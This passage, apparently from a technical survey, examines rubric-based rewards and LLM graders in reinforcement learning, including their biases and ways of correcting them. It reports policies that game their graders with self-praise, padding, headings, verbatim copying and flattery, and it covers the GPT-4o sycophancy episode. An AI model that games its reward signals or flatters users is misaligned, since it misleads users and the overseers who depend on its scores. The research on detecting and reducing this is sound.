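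For creative writing, much of the improvement from using a rubric can come before reinforcement learning starts. Li and colleagues used their rubric to pick the best of several models' responses, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate them, which raised its creative-writing score from 36.0 to 66.9. Reinforcement learning on the rubric scores then added 3.5 points. Without the imitation stage, the model reached only 62.9 after reinforcement learning.

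*Writer-R1* (2026) puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, so that the policy has the requirements before it writes. Usually, only the grader receives the rubric.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric covers only what its writer thought of. In early trials of the checklist method, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers added to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone, without irrelevant material. Huang and colleagues identified the tricks their policy had learned by reading unusually high-scoring responses from their first training runs, then wrote a rubric against them for later runs. One trick was self-praise, such as telling the reader that the advice below was the most relevant.

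Rezaei and colleagues automated these revisions and made them part of each training step. For every prompt, a model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into new weighted criteria and removes duplicates. The grader then scores the responses on both the old and new criteria. If some letters had begun to promise help that the writer couldn't give, this comparison could produce a criterion against such promises.

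Adding criteria to a rubric can make its reward more accurate. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of verdicts on all the criteria that matter, each verdict is 0 or 1, and the rubric contains only some of those criteria. The rubric's reward can then differ from the true one by at most the total weight of the missing criteria. Rezaei and colleagues show that the error in the training update is at most proportional to this missing weight. This argument for adding criteria assumes that the new ones matter and that the grader applies them correctly.

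Training a policy on fixed, human-written rubrics raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, and revising the rubrics raised it to 55.0%. Most of the apparent gain came with longer responses. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the corresponding figures were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%.

Developers can also revise rubrics before training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares candidate rubrics for a prompt by testing them on synthetic pairs of responses, and discourages unnecessary criteria. Each round of revision adds more work because it has to be done separately for every prompt.

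### When every response passes

Even a good rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every letter in a group meets all four criteria above, every reward is 1.0 and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. Even if the grader would rank one letter above the others, the rubric gives them all the same score.

Harder criteria can postpone this. Li and colleagues showed a model two excellent responses to each prompt, asked it what made them exceptional, and added the answers to the rubric. For the condolence letter, "recalls something particular about the father" might become "recalls something that only a person who knew him could have written". Their rubrics for writing tasks average over 30 criteria. Across the whole dataset, even a 235-billion-parameter model scored about 0.6.

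Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, argue that absolute scores are a poor fit for GRPO, which only requires a comparison of the responses in a group. A grader that reads one long report at a time has trouble keeping its scale consistent, and scores on easy or stylistic criteria may reach their maximum while scores on harder ones, such as the use of evidence, can still improve. They keep the rubric but have the grader use it to compare responses.

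In the simplest version, the grader compares eight responses to the same prompt in a knockout tournament. The winner of each comparison gets a point and advances, until one response is left. This takes seven comparisons and gives the responses 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. The researchers shuffle the responses, repeat the tournament several times and rescale the totals so that the best response gets 1 and the worst 0. Three tournaments take 21 comparisons, while comparing every pair once takes 28.

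Yang and colleagues tested this on research reports, with a 7-billion-parameter policy. After two passes through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.1, comparing all pairs scored 50.6, and ordinary GRPO on separate rubric scores scored 41.2. GDPO, which also used separate scores but normalised each one individually, reached 50.7. Some of the trouble with absolute scores may therefore come from how the training algorithm combines them.

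The evidence for tournaments is weaker than the best score suggests. Ten tournament settings scored between 46.0 and 55.1, each in a single training run, and more repetitions did not consistently raise the score. The same grader model supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark scores. Tournaments are also slow. A training run took 68 hours with three tournament repetitions, compared with 11 hours with separate scores.

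A relative score only shows how a response compares with the policy's other responses, so developers can't use the average reward to see whether the policy is improving. A tournament also always has a winner, even if all eight letters are excellent or all eight are bad, so it can turn a trivial preference into a large advantage. If the rubric omits something important, the comparison may omit it as well.

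### When the grader misapplies the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, studied what happens to a policy that trains against a rubric for a long time. Using rubrics from RubricHub, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts.

In each field, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference reward. Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors came from crediting criteria the response hadn't met.

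The researchers measured how much of the policy's apparent progress came from such errors. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

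If the grader newly credits criteria with a total weight of 10 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 4, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising, but the medical policy's reference reward rose only from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher reference rewards, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much. Under the strong grader, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

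These rates cover only new credits, so 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total reward was undeserved. The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the credits that the strong grader gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. Requiring all three members to reject a credit reduces this risk, but it also misses mistakes that only two of them noticed.

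Mahmoud and colleagues had a model describe why the training grader had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases. Three faults recurred:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. A letter that names the father might pass a criterion that also requires a memory of him.
- In 35%, the grader inferred something that the response never stated. It might read "I'm thinking of you" as an offer of help.
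- In 29%, the response covered a related topic but not the specific point. A mention of the father's school might pass a criterion about his work as a teacher.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already told the graders to reject a response that met only part of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should reduce the first kind of error but would do little about the other two. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this change.

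HealthBench was an independent check because neither the training grader nor the panel scored it. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak grader reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a loss of 25%, but its scores imply 19%.) The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score.

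### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a way to detect the decline without them. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, uses the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses. They then calculate how probable the policy finds these responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

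gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it. The gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 26% less probable when the policy can't see the rubric. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

This works because the policy follows a rubric well when it can see one. On the medical prompts, the starting model earned a reference reward of 0.75 with the criteria in its prompt, about twice the most that the policy trained with the weak grader reached without them. In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the reference reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak graders, the training reward was still near its maximum at the end of the run, long after the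 reference reward had peaked. A developer who stopped training when the gap was smallest would have lost almost no reference reward.

Measuring the gap doesn't require a grader, but the gap depends on the rubric. It can show that the policy has stopped moving towards what the rubric describes, but not that the rubric describes the wrong thing.

### When the criteria leave things out

The medical policy trained with the strong grader looked successful by every measure so far. Its training and reference rewards rose together, its gap kept closing and its HealthBench score held up. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare its responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it.

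The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the policy got worse:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with a stronger grader reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak training grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

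A likely explanation is the way the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. No criterion had a negative weight, so a policy could gain a lot by adding material and lose little by adding too much. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

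For a given prompt, responses that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims. But they also contained more claims altogether, and the proportion that were false was almost unrelated to how many of the content criteria they met. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear.

The comparison without the rubric had its own bias. The panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors, to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate response, and to score conciseness separately. A panel with different instructions might have penalized the extra length less, and no people judged the same pairs. On HealthBench's prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, so the size of the effect also depends on the prompts.

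### What these results say about style

Criteria for style and communication made up 11% of the weight in the medical rubrics. A typical one requires clear language that a layperson can understand. The policy met 54% of these criteria before training and 60% afterwards, while its conciseness rating fell by half. A policy can therefore improve on the style criteria in its rubric while its style gets worse in a way they don't cover. A rubric for condolence letters could fail similarly if it rewarded memories, offers of help and kind words but didn't penalize letters for being too long.

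The experiment provides much less evidence about how accurately graders judge style, because most of the criteria concerned facts and the exploitation rates don't separate style from the rest. Checking whether a response mentions a symptom is fairly easy, but even people often disagree about qualities such as whether a letter sounds sincere. The exploitation rate would also be harder to interpret for tone, because it counts a credit as wrong only when all three panel members reject it. If the panel often split over whether a letter was sincere, the rate could stay low while the policy learned to sound insincere.

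## Length, formatting and flattery: measuring these biases and correcting for them

The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics learned to write much longer responses. Graders without a rubric often favour long responses too, along with responses that use lists and headings or agree with the user. Part of this preference is legitimate. A condolence letter that recalls an afternoon with the person who died is longer than one that doesn't, and usually better. Repeating every sentence in slightly different words would make the letter longer still, but worse. A grader has a length bias when it gives credit for that repetition.

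Plotting scores against length can't reveal how much of the credit is undeserved, because in ordinary data the longer letters often do contain more.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

To isolate a bias, researchers use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same response that differ only in the feature under study. For length, they might compare a letter with a copy that also contains phrases like "I wanted to take a moment to write". *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) builds such pairs by asking a language model to add a few explanatory or transitional phrases without changing the meaning. Since the padding adds no content, content can't explain why a grader scores the padded copy higher.

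In practice, a model that rewrites a letter to make it longer may also fix a clumsy sentence. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, deal with this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o first rewrites a response to add the feature, then rewrites the result to take it out again. The grader compares the two rewrites and never sees the original, so any general improvement from rewriting should be present in both versions. They applied this to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. Two measures summarise the results:

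skew = share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the grader's choice differs from the human majority's

A grader's skew should match people's. If readers prefer the bulleted version of a recipe 80% of the time, the grader should too. But a grader can match the human rate and still disagree with people about individual pairs. Suppose people and the grader each prefer the more flattering letter in 50 of 100 pairs. If the grader picks it in the 50 pairs where people picked the other letter, its skew matches theirs, but its miscalibration is 100% because it disagrees with them on every pair.

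Even carefully constructed pairs can differ in content. In the sample pair for length, the short answer reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long version adds a mention of jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and a grader could reasonably give some credit for that. The miscalibration formula also treats a tie among people as a vote against the altered version, so a grader that scores the padded version slightly higher counts as disagreeing with them. That may be too strict for evaluation, but it is less of a problem for training, because GRPO can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage.

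### How much of the reward gain was length

Researchers noticed as early as the 2020 summarisation project that RLHF made responses longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open questions, Stack contains technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences.

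They sorted the responses from before and after training into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared average rewards within each group. If responses of the same length score no higher after training, the whole gain came from writing longer ones. They also ran the training again with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

For WebGPT, the target was 156 tokens, so a response of that length earned 1, while responses of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5.

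| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training on the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

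On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from length, and a formula that did not use the answers' content produced nearly the same win rate as the reward model. Language models imitating human annotators judged the answers, and these models may themselves favour long ones.

That bias can't be the whole explanation, because pressure to write more can also improve a model that starts out too terse. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting model, the result averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens but won 56%, so the training had changed more than the number of words. Without a KL penalty, the same training produced longer answers, at 167 tokens, but a lower win rate of 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach its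 target length by describing things in more detail.

The reward models favored longer answers much more strongly than the labels did. In WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer matches the label 55.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet across eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most pairs and became confident mainly about those in which the longer answer had won, because length is much easier to detect than helpfulness.

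### Graders compared with people

The 2023 experiments showed that length affected reward models' scores, but did not show whether people would have made the same choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their pairs to make that comparison for four reward models, all trained on the same large preference collection, and three general models prompted to compare responses (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half.

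Graders showed the largest skew on formatting, preferring the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists too, however, and the reward models' miscalibration was lower for formatting than for any other feature, at roughly 15%. Graders preferred the wordier version only 60.1% of the time, yet length was one of the features on which the prompted graders disagreed most with people.

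The prompted models chose the more sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs, so they often preferred the flattering response where people did not.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one response contained a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

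More recent measurements confirm that graders differ in how strongly they favour length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares how often graders and people choose the longer response. GPT-4o-mini chose it 11.3 points more often than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more often. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini chose it about 2 points less often. The human baseline also varies by language and criterion. When people judged relevance in Hindi, they preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time, so a grader that did the same wouldn't be showing a bias.

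*Judging the Judges* (Soumik) measures graders' preferences for length and formatting on a scale where 0 means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer responses, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter responses at −0.12. When one response in a pair was missing its end, every grader chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so even the grader that preferred shorter responses could tell a concise answer from an unfinished one. Formatting had a larger effect than length for some graders. The preference for text with headings and lists over plain prose ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance for auditing graders also lists length, grammar and formatting as sources of bias.

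The graders in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. The variation between graders is more useful, because a correction designed for a grader that prefers long answers would strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short ones.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that a GPT-4 judge favours longer answers regardless of quality, and points out that collecting more comparisons by the same method would repeat the error.

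Formatting can even mislead a grader about facts. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to answer questions, with GPT-4o grading the answers. Around step 400, its graded accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. But only 6.7% of the answers graded correct contained the reference answer. That is about 6% of all answers, so the model had hardly improved. It had learned to write with headers, bullets, bold text and a "Key context:" label. The failure did not occur with three other models or with any other mix of rewards in the same set of experiments.

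### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case of training that made a model flatter its users involved human feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

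The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. OpenAI says that such ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not said what the primary signal consisted of, so the episode can't show whether a model grader resists flattery better than users do.

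A change in weights can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose someone asks whether to resign tonight by text message. A frank response scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the user signal, and a flattering one scores 6 and 8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank response wins by 7.4 to 6.4. With equal weights, the flattering response wins by 7.0 to 6.5, although neither signal has changed. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI published no weights.)

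OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. Its user trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on that measure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier in the same week as the longer account, had already attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

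This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people chose the sycophantic response only half the time also counts somewhat against it. However, their participants read replies to opinions attributed to other people, whereas ChatGPT users rated replies to themselves, and flattery may work better on the person being flattered.

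### Instructions and length penalties

The simplest correction is to tell a prompted grader to ignore length. Soumik tested nine strategies for reducing bias. The best one raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. A grader may also take "do not reward length" too literally and stop giving credit for an anecdote that makes a letter longer.

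Another option is to leave the grader alone and adjust its score. Singhal and colleagues tried this length penalty:

corrected reward = reward + (1 − length ÷ N) × σ

N is the maximum length the developer wants, and σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. If N is 400 words and σ is 1, a 100-word letter gains 0.75 points and a 300-word letter gains 0.25. The longer letter therefore needs a grader score half a point higher to get the same total reward.

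On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed because the reward stopped increasing. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average response from 94 tokens under ordinary training to 72, still above the starting model's 59. In comparisons against responses from ordinary training, the shorter responses won 44% and the starting model's won 37%, so evaluators judged the shorter responses somewhat worse than ordinary training's but better than the starting model's.

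The penalty is the same for every word, so a 60-word memory of the father lowers the reward by 0.15 points, as much as 60 words of stock phrases would. If the memory raises the grader's score by less than that, the policy learns to leave it out.

A stronger KL penalty also shortens responses, because it keeps the policy closer to a starting model that wrote less. Tripling it reduced the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the answers won only 45% of comparisons against those from ordinary training. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) explains why no setting of this penalty removes a shortcut. With penalty strength β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

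π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) ÷ β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, R is the reward, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two letters, and the grader gives one of them an undeserved 0.1 points for padding. With β at 0.04, the fully trained policy is 12 times as likely to write the padded letter as the other. With β at 0.12, it is 2.3 times as likely. Raising β reduces the effect of the padding bonus, but it would reduce the effect of a deserved 0.1-point advantage equally.

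### Predicting the verdict at equal length

A regression can estimate how much length contributes before anyone subtracts it. The length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval benchmark, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a model to the grader's verdicts and then asks what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = q + b × d

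The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The variable d is the difference in length, b is the effect of length on the verdict, and q is the log-odds when the lengths are equal. The benchmark's full model also allows for how hard each instruction is.

Suppose a policy's answers are 200 words longer than its rival's and win 69% of comparisons. The log-odds of winning are ln(0.69 ÷ 0.31), or 0.8. If each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log-odds in the regression, length accounts for 0.6. The remaining 0.2 corresponds to a length-adjusted win rate of 55%.

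Correcting for length can change an experiment's conclusion. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, the gain from fixed rubrics disappeared when responses were compared at equal length.

Neither figure is necessarily the true one. If half of the length effect in the example came from useful content, the fair log-odds would be 0.5 and the fair win rate 62%. The regression can't separate useful content from padding, so it removes the benefit of both. It also needs pairs with a range of length differences. If one policy's answers are always much longer, the regression has no data on how they would fare at equal length. Singhal and colleagues had a similar problem on WebGPT and Stack, where responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length.

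A benchmark only needs an average win rate for each policy. Training needs a corrected score for every response.

### Calibrating scores after the fact

Calibration provides such scores by estimating the grader's average error at each length and subtracting it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, describes a way to do this without removing all the credit for length. Human raters score a sample of the texts. The developer then fits a line that predicts the difference between the grader's score and the human average from the length of the text:

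grader score − human score = a + b × length

The regression slope b measures how much more the grader rewards length than people do. Subtracting b × length from each score removes the excess. In the tutorial's simulated data, which had a length bias built in, this regression revealed the bias, but checks of the grader's consistency and its agreement with people did not.

Suppose a grader scores three condolence letters of 100, 200 and 300 words at 6, 7 and 8, and people score them at 6, 6.5 and 7. The gap between the grader's scores and the human scores grows by half a point per 100 words. Subtracting half a point from the grader's second score and a full point from its third makes all three match the human scores.

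Without human ratings, a developer can only fit how the grader's own scores rise with length, which here is one point per 100 words. Subtracting that trend gives every letter a 6. This removes the reward for padding, but also for everything that people liked about the longer letters.

Even the correction that uses human ratings is based on averages, so two 300-word letters receive the same deduction even if one is full of memories and the other is full of filler. The line is also fitted to the responses in the sample. It may not hold if the policy later starts writing 600-word letters, so the developer would need new ratings.

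### Separating quality from length inside the grader

ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, tries to learn the two effects separately. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One produces a quality score and the other a length score, and their sum predicts which response people preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = σ([quality(A) + length(A)] − [quality(B) + length(B)])

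Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The training loss has an extra term that pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. After training the reward model, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length in the researchers' tests.

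Using two heads is more flexible than a fixed penalty per word, because the quality head can still give a long letter a high score if other long letters get low ones. But its scores must not rise with length overall, even when better letters do tend to be longer. For requests that call for detail, such as an explanation of a diagnosis, that constraint makes the quality score less accurate. The constraint also covers only length, so a policy could still raise its score by adding bold text, or by praising the reader in the same number of words.

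### Changing the training pairs

If a grader learns its bias from the preference data, a developer can change the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On the Stack dataset, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens per response, compared with 257 for the policy from ordinary training, and won 57% of comparisons between the two.

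The other datasets gave worse results. On WebGPT, balancing removed the length preference, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. That model had apparently learned mostly to judge length. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, while accuracy dropped from 80% to 73.1%. The only change to the reward models that reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy was adding examples in which a response to the given prompt is preferred to a response to a different prompt. This trained the model to check relevance, but the resulting policies were better than those from ordinary training on only one dataset, Stack.

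Counterfactual pairs can be used for training as well as testing. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither response had a given flaw, had GPT-4o add the flaw to the losing response, and still labeled the original winner as better. For example, if people preferred letter A to letter B, the new pair would have A preferred to a more flattering version of B. The researchers then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

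Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the graders' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the benefit was for vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points.

The treatment increased miscalibration for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so further training against both features overcorrected. In the new examples, the response with the added feature is always the rejected one, so a grader trained on them can learn to penalize a list even in a recipe. A developer should therefore compare a grader's preferences with people's first, and correct only for the features it overvalues.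 Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies with the corrected graders, so the effect on what a policy writes remains untested.

Crome, a method from later in 2025, adds pairs that differ only in a surface feature and labels them as ties. It combines them with pairs in which one response is worse in an important way, such as accuracy, so that the grader learns to respond to important differences and ignore superficial ones. Labeling a pair as a tie corrects the grader less strongly than labeling one response as the loser, but a tie can also be the wrong label. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred the version with a list, and most readers would rather have a concise letter than the same letter padded to twice the length. Training the grader to treat those pairs as equal would teach it to ignore preferences that people hold.

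### When suppressing one shortcut feeds another

All these methods target features the developer already knows about. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead adds penalties during training, as new habits appear in the policy's responses. At step 10 of training on creative writing, it added a penalty for circular, pseudo-profound dialogue. On new prompts, the resulting policy showed the penalised habits less often than a policy trained on the reward model alone. The procedure also drops penalties, but it had to restore some of them later in the run.

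A penalty can also push the policy towards a different shortcut. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents. The rewards were easily computed measures of wording that stood in for the criteria graders use, such as faithfulness to the source. No grader's verdict entered the reward, so the results concern only rewards of this kind.

Nagori tested a common measure against gaming, a formatting penalty that levels off beyond a certain point, in an experiment that also varied whether training included a cleaning step. With the penalty, the policies copied text word for word from the documents at a rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone. Each condition used the same six random seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, this compares the penalty with another correction, not with uncorrected training. A plausible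 reason for the difference is that copied text overlaps perfectly with the source, so copying becomes the easiest way to score well when the penalty makes other tricks less effective.

The copying often replaced the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, Nagori counted only the answers that a policy stated itself. The trained policies averaged 21% accuracy, compared with 51% for the starting models. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A grader without the correct answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful. When a policy stated its answer before copying, the copying added clutter but didn't replace the answer. Some tricks, such as repeating the question inside a tag, did not reduce accuracy.

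Penalising the copying directly creates another problem. *Copying Is Not Grounding* used the smallest penalty that stopped a copied sentence from earning more than one the policy had written itself. Even this penalty drove the policy away from the source passages, and the policy began refusing to answer.

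## Why graders favour text written by models

Many graders favour text that a language model wrote, and some favour their own text in particular. This preference is harder to measure than one for length or headings, because a developer can count words and headings. During training the policy writes every response, so the grader never has to choose between a person's response and a model's. But if wording typical of models scores higher than equally good wording of another kind, each update makes the policy's responses a little more typical of models.

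### When the grader's own answer is better

Testing a grader for self-preference requires an independent judgment of which response is better. Without one, a count of how often the grader picks its own response over another model's is weak evidence, because its own responses may be better. For example, a grader that picks its own condolence letter in 80 of 100 pairs may have written the better letter in all 80.

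In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and code to test whether models are right to prefer their own answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems also judged more accurately. They chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

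Both figures can be true because the grader's own answer was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it picks all 96. If it also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four, that adds about 3.4 wrong picks. It then picks its own answer about 99.4 times, and 96 of those picks, or about 97%, are correct.

The 86% needn't come from favouritism, though. A model that has made a mistake in algebra may find the same mistake convincing whoever makes it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's losing answer with a losing answer from a different model:

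self-preference = P(grader picks its own inferior answer) − P(grader picks another model's inferior answer)

A grader might pick a weaker letter it wrote over a better one 40% of the time, and pick another model's weaker letter over the same better one 35% of the time. In that case, only 5 of the 40 percentage points are self-preference, and the other 35 are poor judgement.

When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, only about half of the results stayed statistically significant. One of the datasets was AlpacaEval, whose requests are open-ended, so three other models voted on which response was better. On this dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior responses a 37.6% chance of being the better ones, but only 4.9 points of that exceeded the control. The 32-billion-parameter version favoured its inferior responses less, at 22.3%, but 11.9 points of that exceeded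 the control. Qwen models of 3 billion parameters or fewer showed no excess over the control.

Having graders reason before the verdict is one proposed remedy for self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that graders who did so picked their own wrong answers less often. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this reduction after subtracting the control, so reasoning may improve a grader's judgement in general without reducing self-preference much.

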